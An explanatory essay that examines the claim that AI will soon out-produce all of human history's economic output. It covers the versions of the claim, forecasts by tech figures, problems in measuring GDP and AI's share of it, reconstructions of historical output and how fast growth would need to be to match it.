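# Will AI soon produce more economic value than all of human history? The claim and how economists assess it

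## The claim, who makes it and what it assumes

Some technologists and investors expect artificial intelligence to make the world economy grow many times faster than it ever has. The boldest prediction is that a few years of AI-driven growth would produce more economic value than all of human history so far. This assumes both that AI will become capable enough and that economies will respond with such growth, and people who agree about AI's capabilities often disagree sharply about the economic effects.

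Economists usually measure what a country produces by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services it makes in a year. A loaf of bread counts as a final good, but the flour in it is not counted separately because the price of the loaf already includes it. Gross world product (GWP) is the same sum for the whole planet. If every price doubled overnight, GDP would double even though the country produced nothing more, so economists remove the effect of general price changes and call the result real output. For the claim to be true, AI would have to produce more than humanity's cumulative output, which is the sum of real output in every year from the first human beings to today.

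### Three versions of the claim

Taken literally, the claim is that the world's total real output over the next few years will exceed all its real output up to now. This is the output version of the claim. It counts everything the world produces in those years, including goods and services that people would have produced without AI.

The AI-only version is harder to satisfy because it counts only output that would not have existed without AI, and that output alone must exceed the total output of human history. Testing it requires estimating how much the economy would have produced without AI and subtracting that from actual output.

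Another version of the claim is that AI will create more wealth than now exists. Wealth is what people own at a given moment, such as houses, land, machines and shares in companies. Output is what they produce over a period of time. People have already eaten, burned or worn out most of what humans ever produced, so today's wealth is a poor measure of past output. Wealth can also rise without anyone producing anything, as when investors decide that a company will be very profitable in ten years and bid up its shares now.

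A village bakery shows how much the versions can differ. Suppose the village has baked 100 loaves a year for 50 years, 5,000 in all, and its ovens and grain are worth 300 loaves. Then somebody invents a much better oven. The output version comes true if the village bakes more than 5,000 loaves in the next five years. The AI-only version comes true if it bakes more than 5,500, since the old ovens would have baked 500 anyway. The wealth version comes true if the invention adds more than 300 loaves' worth to the value of what the villagers own, which might happen before the oven is used if favourable rumours about it raise that value enough.

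"A few years" is also ambiguous. It can mean the next few years, or a few years of very fast growth whenever that growth arrives. Someone who expects the boom in the 2050s could accept the claim only in the second sense. Anyone who says "soon" is committed to the first sense, or something close to it.

### The nearest statements on record

These forecasts usually come as growth rates or as multiples. The growth rate is the percentage by which real output rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. The world economy has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of about 23 years. Because growth compounds, large multiples are more extreme than they look. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, whose essay features in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), calculated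 that "10 times richer in 15 years" means growth of 16.6 percent a year and a world 100 times richer after 30 years. Writers on the subject use "explosive growth" for even faster rates. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sets the threshold at 30 percent a year, about ten times the historical rate. At that rate, the world economy doubles every two to three years.

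Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, has made the numerical forecast closest to the claim. In *Elon Musk*, a 17 March 2026 episode of the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he said, "I'd say the economy is 10 times its current size in 10 years." He added that the true figure would be greater, and called tenfold growth in roughly ten years "a fairly comfortable prediction", barring something like a third world war. He did not specify the world economy in that sentence, but he had been talking about Earth's economy a few minutes earlier.

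Growing tenfold in ten years means growing about 26 percent a year, or doubling every three years. If the whole world economy grew smoothly at that rate, it would produce about 44 times its present annual output over the ten years. With ordinary growth of 3 percent a year, it would produce about 12 times, so the extra output credited to AI would equal about 32 years of present output. Whether 44 or 32 years' worth is enough to exceed the output of all human history depends on how large that total is, and Musk made no comparison with history.

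He has also made bolder forecasts. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (January 2026) quotes his prediction that double-digit growth would come within 12 to 18 months and that "triple-digit is possible within ~5 years." Triple-digit growth means that the economy at least doubles every year. In the March conversation, however, he predicted that money would stop being relevant, which is hard to reconcile with any forecast about GDP, because economists calculate GDP from prices.

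Sholto Douglas, a technical lead at the AI company Anthropic, made a more modest comparison in a video clip from autumn 2026. *Anthropic研究员：2030年代，普通人或比今天的富豪过得更好*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports him saying that if spending on computing power for AI keeps growing fast, AI could add productive capacity equal to a second world GDP by the early 2030s. The wording is a Chinese editor's paraphrase, so its exact terms may not be reliable. The forecast depends on that spending growth, and it concerns capacity, which an economy may not fully use. Even at full use, AI on that scale would add only one year's worth of present-day world output each year. If all of history's output equals a given number of years of present-day output, AI would take that many years to match it.

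Douglas spoke at greater length in an interview that the investor Joe Lonsdale recorded in August and released on 2 October 2026. In a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), Douglas and his colleague Nicholas Marwell describe technology that would otherwise take centuries to develop arriving within ten or twenty years, and a "post-scarcity" world in which nearly everything costs little more than the energy needed to make it. Marwell adds that each further unit of intelligence may be worth exponentially more than the one before. That would explain why a company might keep spending on better models while the price of last year's models falls, but it does not provide an estimate of world output.

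Such statements are easily exaggerated when repeated, as an earlier remark by Douglas shows. In a widely shared post, he advised "pricing in economic doublings" when thinking about the 2030s, and Musk endorsed it. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a news brief, interprets this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the quoted words give no doubling time. An economy that doubled twice in the 2030s would grow at about 15 percent a year, which is extraordinary by any past standard but far below 100 percent.

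Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made an older and better-known comparison with all of history in *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay published on 16 March 2021 about how to share the wealth he expected from AI. Altman (2021) predicted that technological progress over the next 100 years would be "far larger than all we've made" since humans tamed fire and invented the wheel. Like the literal claim, this compares the future with the whole past, but it concerns technology, which has no agreed unit, and covers a century. Altman also asked readers to imagine the price of housing, food, education and everything else halving every two years for decades. If incomes held steady, the amount people could buy would grow by about 41 percent a year. He presented this as something technology could deliver but didn't say when.

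Musk forecast a multiple of present output, Douglas a second world economy's worth of capacity, and Altman a century of invention. None of these statements is the literal claim in any of its three versions, so it would be unfair to attribute the claim to any of the three men. Others in the same circles have forecast growth rates. The OODA Loop brief cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as forecasting annual growth of 10 to 15 percent, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as forecasting 30 percent or more.

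The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Musk, Altman and Amodei count among their influences according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, made an earlier version of this argument. He reasoned that incomes grow because workers become more productive, that better technology makes them more productive, and that an AI able to improve itself would make technology improve ever faster. He seldom put numbers on this, but in January 2001 he wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, and that growth would keep speeding up. The FAI essay points out that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years: 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. One failed forecast does not refute an argument about machines that did not exist at the time, but it is a reason to want the steps of the argument written out.

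People who make the claim may also have a financial stake in AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, put Musk's net worth above $1.1 trillion after SpaceX sold shares to the public, and noted his aim that humanoid robots should one day make up 80 percent of Tesla's value. Those robots have had several production delays. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, relayed an estimate that the roughly 1,360 people Anthropic hired in 2025, the year Douglas joined, would hold an average of $70 million to $95 million each if the company were worth $2 trillion. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the market has since valued it at rather less than that. The group average is also not evidence of Douglas's own holding. Altman leads a company that sells AI. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wrote that AI companies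 that dwell on the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists", and that too much "talking your book", promoting what one has already invested in, is bad for the soul.

This stake is surely a reason to discount the claim somewhat. But people who expect an AI boom tend to work on AI, so the belief may just as easily have led to the stake. It is more useful to look at the argument.

### The argument, premise by premise

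The labour share is the fraction of a country's income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and land. 赵 reported in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, put the labour share at 60 cents of each dollar in September 2026. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery gets more loaves from the same bakers and ovens by using a better recipe, its TFP has risen. TFP is economists' usual measure of technical progress.

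People who make forecasts like Musk's rarely explain every step of their reasoning. The following case for the literal claim combines what they do say with steps added to fill the gaps.

1. **Economic value means output.** "Value" has to be something that one can add up over years and compare across centuries, and real output is the obvious candidate. The choice matters, because GDP leaves out much that people value, such as whatever they get free of charge.

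2. **History's total is finite, and one can estimate it.** Nobody kept accounts in the Stone Age, so the estimate has to rest on rough figures for how many people were alive and how much each of them produced. The total fixes how fast growth would have to be.

3. **AI can replace human labour broadly.** The relevant idea is AGI, which here means AI able to do every task that people can do, physical tasks included, by way of robots. Musk put the premise in its barest form in January 2026, in a conversation whose transcript the World Economic Forum published: with enough humanoid robots, output is the average productivity per robot times the number of robots. People have dropped out of the formula altogether. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a podcast interview with a researcher who has influenced many leaders of AI companies, starts from the human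 brain, which runs on 20 watts, a fraction of a cent's worth of electricity an hour. Shulman asks what would follow if AI could do the work of top professionals on the same power.

4. **Replacing labour lifts growth to tens of percent a year.** Labour is the largest input to production by share of income, and nobody can build more workers in a factory. Robots are different. A society can put part of this year's output into making more of them, and those can help to make the next batch; Altman's essay already had robots building robots and so driving down the cost of hiring one. AI might also do research, in which case TFP would rise faster too. A defender of the claim can rely on either route, or on both together.

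5. **No bottleneck stops it.** A bottleneck is a task or resource that stays slow or scarce and so limits output however abundant everything else becomes. Land, energy, permits and jobs that people insist on giving to other people are all candidates. Even enthusiasts name some. In the Lonsdale interview one of the two Anthropic researchers was more worried about whether there would be enough laboratories to make use of AI's help in biology than about whether the AI would be good enough to help.

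6. **It starts within a few years.** In the same interview the two researchers thought it very likely that models would match or exceed all humans within the next few years, first at everything people do on a computer and in the physical world once robotics has caught up. Other forecasts were a little slower. At the start of 2026, as *Kurzweilomics Revisited* records, the AI Futures Model had fully automated AI coders arriving by 2031, and the forecasting site Metaculus dated "strong AGI" to 2033.

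The output version needs all six premises. If AI can do every job but energy stays scarce, the fifth premise fails, and the claim would be false even though people might become several times richer over a generation. If only the sixth fails, the claim would come true later than predicted. The AI-only version also needs a defensible estimate of growth without AI. The wealth version needs only that investors believe something like premises three to six will hold and pay for shares accordingly. The wealth exists on paper as soon as they do, whatever the economy later produces.

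## What counts as economic value

The wealth that investors create by bidding up AI shares can also vanish, and it might vanish because AI succeeds. In November 2026 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs a hedge fund, warned his investors that superintelligent AI could destroy as much as $500 trillion of existing wealth. *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (Landymore, 2026) reports his reasoning. If AI speeds up space travel enough for companies to mine asteroids in the early 2030s, gold will become plentiful and cheap. If robots can build anything anywhere, houses will lose much of the value their location gave them. Aschenbrenner doubts that even Nvidia, which designs AI chips, can survive in its current form for more than a few years. His fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026 after betting heavily on AI shares, so his timing deserves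 little trust. But the scenario is coherent, because people can have more gold, buildings and computing power than before while what they already own is worth less.

### Output, revenue, wealth and benefit

GDP and company revenue are both flows, measured as amounts per year. But adding up revenues overstates output because one firm's revenue is often another firm's cost. If a law firm pays an AI company $1 million and charges households $5 million for its advice, the two firms' revenues total $6 million, but only the $5 million of legal advice counts toward GDP. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) point out in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, that national accountants treat most AI production as an intermediate good, so GDP doesn't count it separately.

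Wealth is a stock, meaning an amount held at a given moment. It includes market capitalisation, which is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. Share prices depend on expected profits, so market capitalisation can double or halve in a year when the company's output barely changes.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. A traveller who would have paid $60 for a $20 train ticket gets a surplus of $40, none of which appears in GDP.

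AI could push these measures in opposite directions within a single industry. Suppose a tax firm prepares 10,000 returns a year at $500 each. It takes in $5 million, pays its staff $4 million, and makes a profit of $1 million, and investors value it at $15 million. Then several competing companies offer AI that does the job equally well for $20, and 50,000 people buy it. The number of returns rises fivefold, but revenue from them falls from $5 million to $1 million, and the old firm's shares become worthless. The original customers save a total of $4.8 million a year, and the new customers also gain something, since otherwise they wouldn't have bought it.

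The effect on the country's GDP depends on where the customers spend the money they save and whether the advisers find other work. If the advisers do, real GDP rises. AI would seem to have destroyed value if it were judged by the tax firm's returns to shareholders, and to have created very little if it were judged by the AI companies' revenue.

### Why the old wage is the wrong price

Musk's formula for output is the number of robots times the average productivity of each. Estimating the value of that output by multiplying the number of people whose work AI will do by their current wages would overstate it, because a wage is a price, and prices fall when something becomes plentiful.

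In *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the economist Anton Korinek gives the example of a business that pays a consultant $100,000 for a study of how to reorganise itself, and then an AI that can do the study for $5,000. Suppose that ten firms a year bought such studies at the old price and 1,000 buy them at the new one. The AI's studies are worth $100 million at the consultant's fee, but customers pay $5 million for them. The benefit to customers is somewhere in between, because only the first ten were willing to pay $100,000. The others might include a corner shop for which a study of where to put the till is worth $5,000 but nowhere near $100,000.

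The price is also unlikely to stop falling at $5,000. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. If the price of the consultant's study fell 13-fold a year, it would drop from $100,000 to about $7,700 after one year, $590 after two and $46 after three. Valuing the work at the old fee would then overstate its price about 2,200-fold.

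That rate may not carry over to finished work. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and they found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after an AI first reaches it, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. In a comment on their article, a reader named Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall may be a subsidy. Other measures show a much slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper on price indexes for AI, cites an OECD index of quality-adjusted model prices that fell about 80 percent, or fivefold, between March 2023 and January 2025. At Epoch's rate, prices would have fallen about 110-fold in those 22 months.

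Even with a much slower fall, valuing machines at human wages gives absurd results. A clerk with pencil and paper might take a minute to do a long multiplication. A modern phone can do about a trillion arithmetic operations a second, as many as about 60 trillion clerks. At $1,000 a year each, those clerks would earn roughly 500 times the world's current annual output. By that standard, a single phone would be enough to make the claim true.

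### Adding up goods whose prices move apart

Real output has the same problem. To remove the effect of price changes, economists value the quantities produced in different years at the same prices, so they have to choose which year's prices to use. The choice usually matters little, but when one good becomes a thousand times cheaper, it can determine the answer.

Suppose an economy spends 99 on human services and 1 on computing. The quantity of computing then grows 1,000-fold while its price falls to a thousandth of what it was, and services don't change, so people still spend 99 on services and 1 on computing. How much has real output grown?

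| Method | Calculation | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices (Laspeyres index) | (99 + 1,000) ÷ (99 + 1) | 11-fold |
| New prices (Paasche index) | (99 + 1) ÷ (99 + 0.001) | about 1 percent |
| Fisher index, start against end | square root of (10.99 × 1.0101) | about 3.3-fold |
| Chained index, with a constant 1 percent share | 1,000 to the power 0.01 | about 7 percent |

Measuring growth at old prices values each new unit of computing as highly as the first, when computing was scarce, while measuring it at new prices values even the first unit at almost nothing. The Fisher index multiplies the two growth estimates together and takes the square root. This is a reasonable compromise when the estimates are 2 and 3 percent, but an odd one when they are 1 percent and 11-fold.

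Chaining measures the change in small steps rather than all at once. It calculates the growth in each step at the prices of the time, then multiplies the steps together. Output growth in each step is the average growth of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. Here computing has 1 percent of spending, so a 1 percent rise in computing adds 0.01 percent to output. A thousandfold rise takes about 694 such steps, which together raise output by 7 percent.

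Statistical offices use chained indexes. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results, according to its handbook, *Estimating Methods* (2023). The international standard for national accounts suggests chaining yearly Laspeyres indexes instead, according to the IMF. Yearly steps are fairly coarse when prices fall this fast. If the thousandfold change took three years, which is close to Epoch's pace, the American method would give growth of about 15 percent and the other about 30 percent, both far below 11-fold.

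The United States stopped using fixed prices to calculate real GDP in 1996, after computers had begun to distort the figures. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones 2002) showed that the American economy would have grown by 6.6 percent in 1998 at 1992 prices, against just under 4 percent with chaining. Jones also warned that the parts of a chained total do not add up to the whole, so a fast-growing sector's "real" output could one day exceed real GDP. The same problem applies to AI, and a sector's share of current spending is a safer guide to its size.

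All of this depends on statisticians measuring the price of computing properly. They use hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and compares prices with those characteristics held constant (Conversable Economist, *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI*, 2026). They apply it cautiously. Korinek and McKelvey note that price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year count as outliers in official statistics, while their own price index for AI use falls by 94 percent a year.

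With that index, they estimate that "AI GDP", the part of output that comes from AI computation, grew by more than 2,500 percent in 2025. The Import AI newsletter *AI oversight is difficult*, which covered the paper, gives the figures as about $250 billion in current dollars and growth of roughly 2,600 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey do not extrapolate this growth, and they warn that better benchmark scores may not translate into economic value. Two more years at that rate would take AI GDP to about $180 trillion at 2025 prices, more than the world now produces in a year, and a third would take it to nearly $5,000 trillion. But this extrapolation values abundant computing at the price it had when it was scarce, as in the first row of the table.

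So anyone who makes the claim about output should mean chained output. Changing the reference year then rescales every year alike, so it doesn't affect how the future compares with the past. But the claim becomes much harder to satisfy. A thousandfold rise in computing would raise output even tenfold only if a third of all spending went to computing throughout. Otherwise AI has to produce far more of the other things people buy, the 99 in the example.

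### Gains that GDP misses

Economic value can be real even if it doesn't show up in GDP. In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of firewood, then lit a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, and recorded the light from each with a meter. He wanted to track the price of light itself, whatever device supplied it. Tim Harford's BBC article *Why the falling cost of light matters* converts his results into hours of labour. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, 60 hours of work paid for 52 years of that light.

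Conventional price indexes miss most of this because they track the prices of candles, then kerosene, then bulbs, but leave out the gain from each switch. Nordhaus, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, calculated that they understate growth in the output of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Light is an extreme case and a small part of anyone's budget, so the error in total output must be far smaller, but many other goods have also changed radically.

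In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) tried to allow for all new goods at once. He remarked that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his income but lose the right to buy anything invented after 1800, yet conventional estimates would record no loss. In some models of growth, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of kinds of goods. De Long judged that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on things that did not exist in 1800 and a quarter on things that did, so he multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four. He did this "somewhat arbitrarily", and the share of spending on new goods is a poor measure of how many kinds of goods there are. The ­adjustment matters a good deal for the claim because it cuts the value of everything produced before 1800 to roughly a quarter of the conventional estimate, which makes history's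 total easier to exceed.

Free digital services are a newer gap, since a search engine or chatbot that charges nothing adds little to GDP beyond what advertisers pay. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have tried to fill this gap with GDP-B, a measure based on surveys of how much money people would accept to give up a product for a while. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls such work a major advance but notes that it takes people's preferences as given, even when someone has manipulated them. For example, a person hooked on an app may demand a lot of money to stop using it.

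Counting consumer surplus would help the claim less than its defenders might hope, because they would have to count it for the past as well. For most of history, people mainly produced food they needed to survive, and no payment would be enough to make a hungry person give up bread. If that kind of benefit counts, the total that AI has to exceed may be infinite.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that better measurement would not fix the deepest problem with real GDP. Real GDP would track well-being if everyone had the same tastes and divided their budget in the same proportions whether rich or poor. But the rich spend a smaller share on food than the hungry do. Trammell imagines an economy that makes only food and makes 5 percent more of it each year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1 percent a year. People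 have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music too. But as they become sated with food, they spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP ends up lower than if they had never been invented, although people eat the same amount.

Trammell concludes that self-replicating, general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure economic value in both the Stone Age and the 2030s with a single number. Defenders of the claim could still argue that AI will transform people's lives even if real GDP doesn't grow especially fast. They may well be right, but that is a claim about prosperity, and nobody has a way to add up prosperity over all of history.

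### Growth and what people want

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, thinks most of the debate starts with the wrong question. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (3 December 2026), she complains that studies of AI ask how much more it will enable people to produce but seldom ask what the extra production is for. Output has value only because it meets somebody's needs, and once a technology has fully met a need, that need stops driving growth.

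Coyle's first example is printing. In the 15th century, scribes took about two years to make an illuminated manuscript, and all of Europe produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. Printing helped bring about the Scientific Revolution and mass literacy, but today it accounts for 0.5 percent of British GDP, although a monk at the time might have predicted that it would become the main source of growth. Electricity generation accounts for about 2 percent. Coyle likewise expects whatever AI makes abundant to become cheap and take a smaller share of spending. Value will then move to what stays scarce, which she thinks will be trust, human relationships and things made by hand.

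Although printing and electricity have small shares today, their gains turn up in everything people do with books and power, and Coyle says herself that today's economy would not exist without them. Her argument is strongest against forecasts that infer the economy's future value directly from what AI can do. It is weaker against a defender of the claim who expects AI and robots to meet new wants as well as old ones, since the machines in the claim, unlike a printing press, are supposed to nurse the sick and build houses. Those machines still could not supply the things people value because a human being provides them, and nobody knows how much of their income people will choose to spend on those.

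### How much of the output is AI's

The AI-only version of the claim also requires deciding how much of the output to credit to AI, because nearly everything AI helps to produce takes people, buildings, electricity and older machines too.

One method is to credit each input with what it earns. Suppose that a baker, an oven and an AI system that controls the oven make 120 loaves a day. The baker earns 70 loaves' worth in wages, the oven's owner gets 45 and the AI company gets 5, which together account for all 120. But if competition among AI companies halves the price the bakery pays for the AI system, the AI's credited contribution also halves, even though the system does the same work as before.

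Another method is to ask what the bakery would lose without each input. Without the AI, the baker and the oven make 100 loaves, so the AI contributes 20. Without the oven, the baker makes 20 over an open fire, so the oven contributes 100. Without the baker there is no bread, so the baker contributes all 120. That makes 240 loaves, twice what the bakery produces. Each figure is a correct measure of the loss from removing one input, but adding them counts the same loaves more than once.

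A third method, from Korinek and McKelvey, treats AI as if it were a separate country trading with the human economy. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute.) The AI economy imports electricity and maintenance, sells its services to people, and invests by training new models. This keeps the accounts clear and would show early if AI began to produce mostly for its own growth. But the measured size of the AI economy still depends on what people pay for AI's services, so this method has the same weakness as the first.

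The AI-only version requires the second kind of figure, the 20 loaves. For the whole world, that figure depends on excess growth, the part of the growth rate that would not have occurred without AI. The 32 years' worth of extra output in Musk's forecast was such a figure, and it was based on the assumption that growth would otherwise have stayed at 3 percent.

That assumption matters a lot when AI makes discoveries. Suppose an AI finds a better battery material in 2028, and factories use it for the next 50 years. If the AI company sold its services for a fixed fee, the first method counts only the fee. But if chemists would have found the material in 2040 anyway, counting all 50 years of better batteries would greatly overstate AI's contribution, which is the gain from having the material 12 years early. Nobody can observe when chemists would have found it.

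## How much all of human history has produced, and how fast growth would have to be

Governments began to publish national accounts only in the twentieth century, so economists have to reconstruct all earlier figures for world output from estimates of population and output per person.

### Reconstructing past output

The best-known figures come from Angus Maddison, a British economist whose work a team at the University of Groningen now continues. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) uses World Bank data from 1990 onward. For earlier years, it works backwards from the 1990 figure using growth rates from the Maddison Project back to 1820 and from Maddison's older database back to AD 1. The results are in international dollars, an imaginary currency that buys the same amount everywhere, so a haircut in Delhi counts as much as an identical one in Zurich.

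De Long wanted to estimate output going back a million years, much further than Maddison had. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, the world's population had grown faster when people were richer. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person, in 1990 prices. If this is because people raise more surviving children when they have food to spare, as Thomas Malthus believed, then the relationship should hold for earlier centuries too, and economists can infer output per person from population growth.

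The Stone Age population hardly grew, so De Long's method puts output at about $340 per person a year, barely enough to live on. His estimate rises to $404 in AD 1, $512 in 1500, $722 in 1800 and $6,103 in 2000. These figures leave out his allowance for new goods. Maddison preferred the simpler assumption that people everywhere lived close to subsistence until 1500, which gives similar results.

Either way, the figures are only as reliable as the population estimates behind them, and those are poor. Newberry reviewed six sets of estimates in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and concluded that all six rest on "educated guess-work". Many later researchers drew on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The pair estimated the population before 10,000 BC partly from how densely gorillas live today, and joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled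 figures out of the sky".

The estimates mostly agree, but largely because researchers copied and adjusted each other's numbers. De Long warned that the agreement doesn't make them correct. One of the few dissenters puts the population of 5000 BC at eight times everyone else's figure. HYDE, the database Newberry considers the most accurate, gives a margin of error of 1 percent for 2000, 10 percent for 1800, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 95 percent for 10,000 BC. It also gives a more cautious set of margins, each twice as wide.

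De Long's method passes these errors on to income. In his series, the average person in 1300 produced $331 a year, less than a hunter-gatherer in 25,000 BC, because his source shows no world population growth during the thirteenth century. The population may indeed not have grown, but the income figure adds no independent evidence. Such errors matter a great deal to economists like David Roodman, who look for a pattern in how growth has accelerated over the millennia, but much less to the sum of all output, because so much of it is recent.

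### The Economist's chart, brought up to date

In June 2011 The Economist published a chart of two thousand years of output. It showed that 55 percent of everything produced since AD 1 was produced in the twentieth century and another 23 percent from 2001 to 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economist has an elegant picture* (2011). That makes 78 percent since 1900, as Cahill pointed out in *2000 years of GDP in one chart* (2011). The first nineteen centuries account for the other 22 percent, although they contain about two-thirds of all the years of human life lived in the period.

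These shares can be used to express all of history's output in years of output at the 2010 rate. Because output was growing, the world produced only about 8.6 times as much from 2001 to 2010 as in 2010 alone. If that was 23 percent of history's total, the total was about 37 years of output at the 2010 rate. *2,000 Yrs. in One Chart* (Perry, 2011) quotes the magazine as putting the share at "over 23%", so the total may be slightly lower.

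Between 2011 and 2026 the world produced about 21 more years' worth of output at the 2010 rate, bringing the total since AD 1 to 58 years' worth. Annual output has grown by about 65 percent since 2010, including the 3.1 percent growth for 2026 that the International Monetary Fund forecast in October, as reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The total therefore equals about 35 years of output at the 2026 rate (58 ÷ 1.65). About half of everything produced since AD 1 has been produced since the start of 2001.

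The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126 trillion using market exchange rates, or $223 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. The total for all of human history is then about $4,400 trillion by the first measure or $7,800 trillion by the second. Expressing that total in years of present output mostly avoids the choice between measures.

De Long's figures give nearly the same result. With linear interpolation between the dates he gives, total output from AD 1 to 2000 equals 38 years of output at the 2000 rate. Extending the figures to the present with later growth rates gives a total of 34 years at the 2026 rate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everyone in this field starts from Maddison's estimates.

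### Output before AD 1

All of human history includes the people who lived before AD 1, and De Long's figures for them add about five years of present output. About four of the five come from before 10,000 BC. There were at most a few million people then, each producing very little, but the period was extremely long. Nearly a year and a half of present output comes from before 300,000 BC, when earlier human species were alive, so the total depends slightly on who counts as human.

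A rough check suggests that De Long's figures may overstate Stone Age output. Newberry cites an estimate by the demographers Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub that between 8 and 9 billion people lived between 190,000 BC and 10,000 BC. If they lived for 25 years on average and each produced $340 a year, together they produced about 0.8 years of present output. De Long's figures for the same period give 1.9 years. Both numbers are guesses, but the difference is only about one year of present output, out of a total of nearly forty.

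Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020) also estimated this total, in *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands*. They argue that the world's energy use is proportional to everything it has ever produced, but their estimate can be used without accepting that theory. To estimate output before AD 1, they assumed that the running total was then growing at the same rate as the population, about 0.059 percent a year. The world was then producing about $147 billion a year in 2010 prices, which is 0.059 percent of about $250 trillion. There is no direct evidence for the assumption, and they also tried half and double the $250 trillion.

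Garrett and colleagues' $250 trillion is only 7.3 percent of their total for 2017. They calculated that the world had produced 60 percent of that total since 1980. From 2010 to 2017, annual output averaged 2.33 percent of the running total, which makes the total about 43 years of output. With the growth since then, it is about 42 years at the 2026 rate. This is higher than the other estimates partly because they used market exchange rates, which give less weight to poor countries that have grown quickly. That lowers measured growth, which makes past output larger compared with present output.

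| Basis of the estimate | Period covered | Years of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist's shares | since AD 1 | 35 |
| De Long, without new goods | since AD 1 | 34 |
| De Long, without new goods | since 1,000,000 BC | 39 |
| De Long, with new goods | since 1,000,000 BC | 31 |
| Garrett and colleagues | all of history | 42 |

De Long's allowance for new goods lowers his total by about eight years. Newberry would leave it out as openly arbitrary.

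All these estimates fall between 30 and 45 years. Doubling all of De Long's figures for the time before 1800 would raise his total without new goods only from 39 years to 47. The calculations below use 35 years, then test how much that choice matters.

### How long it would take to match history

Call history's total output C and present annual output Y, so that C/Y is 35 years. Suppose that output grows from now on at a steady continuous rate g. After t years, annual output will be Y multiplied by e to the power gt. Adding up the output of the next T years gives:

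Y × (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

History is matched when this sum equals C. Solving for T gives the number of years it takes:

**T = ln(1 + gC/Y) ÷ g**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of raising e to a power. The continuous rate g is slightly lower than the annual growth rate because it compounds at every moment. An annual rate of 3 percent corresponds to a g of ln(1.03), or 0.0296. Multiplying that by 35 gives 1.03, and adding 1 gives 2.03. The natural logarithm of 2.03 is 0.71, and dividing that by 0.0296 gives 24 years.

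If the world economy keeps growing at 3 percent, by about 2050 it will have produced as much again as in all of history up to now, even without AI. Both the cumulative total and annual output will then have doubled, so matching all previous output again will take roughly another 24 years. Something close to this has just happened. Between 2001 and 2026 the world produced about 18 years' worth of present output. On De Long's figures without new goods, it had produced 16 years' worth between AD 1 and 2000, or 21 if the count starts a million years ago. An economy growing at an ordinary modern rate outproduces all of previous history in about a generation, so the claim about AI is remarkable only for the speed involved.

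| Annual growth | Years for output to double | Years to match all of history (C/Y = 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 20.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 15.4 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| 24% | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 |
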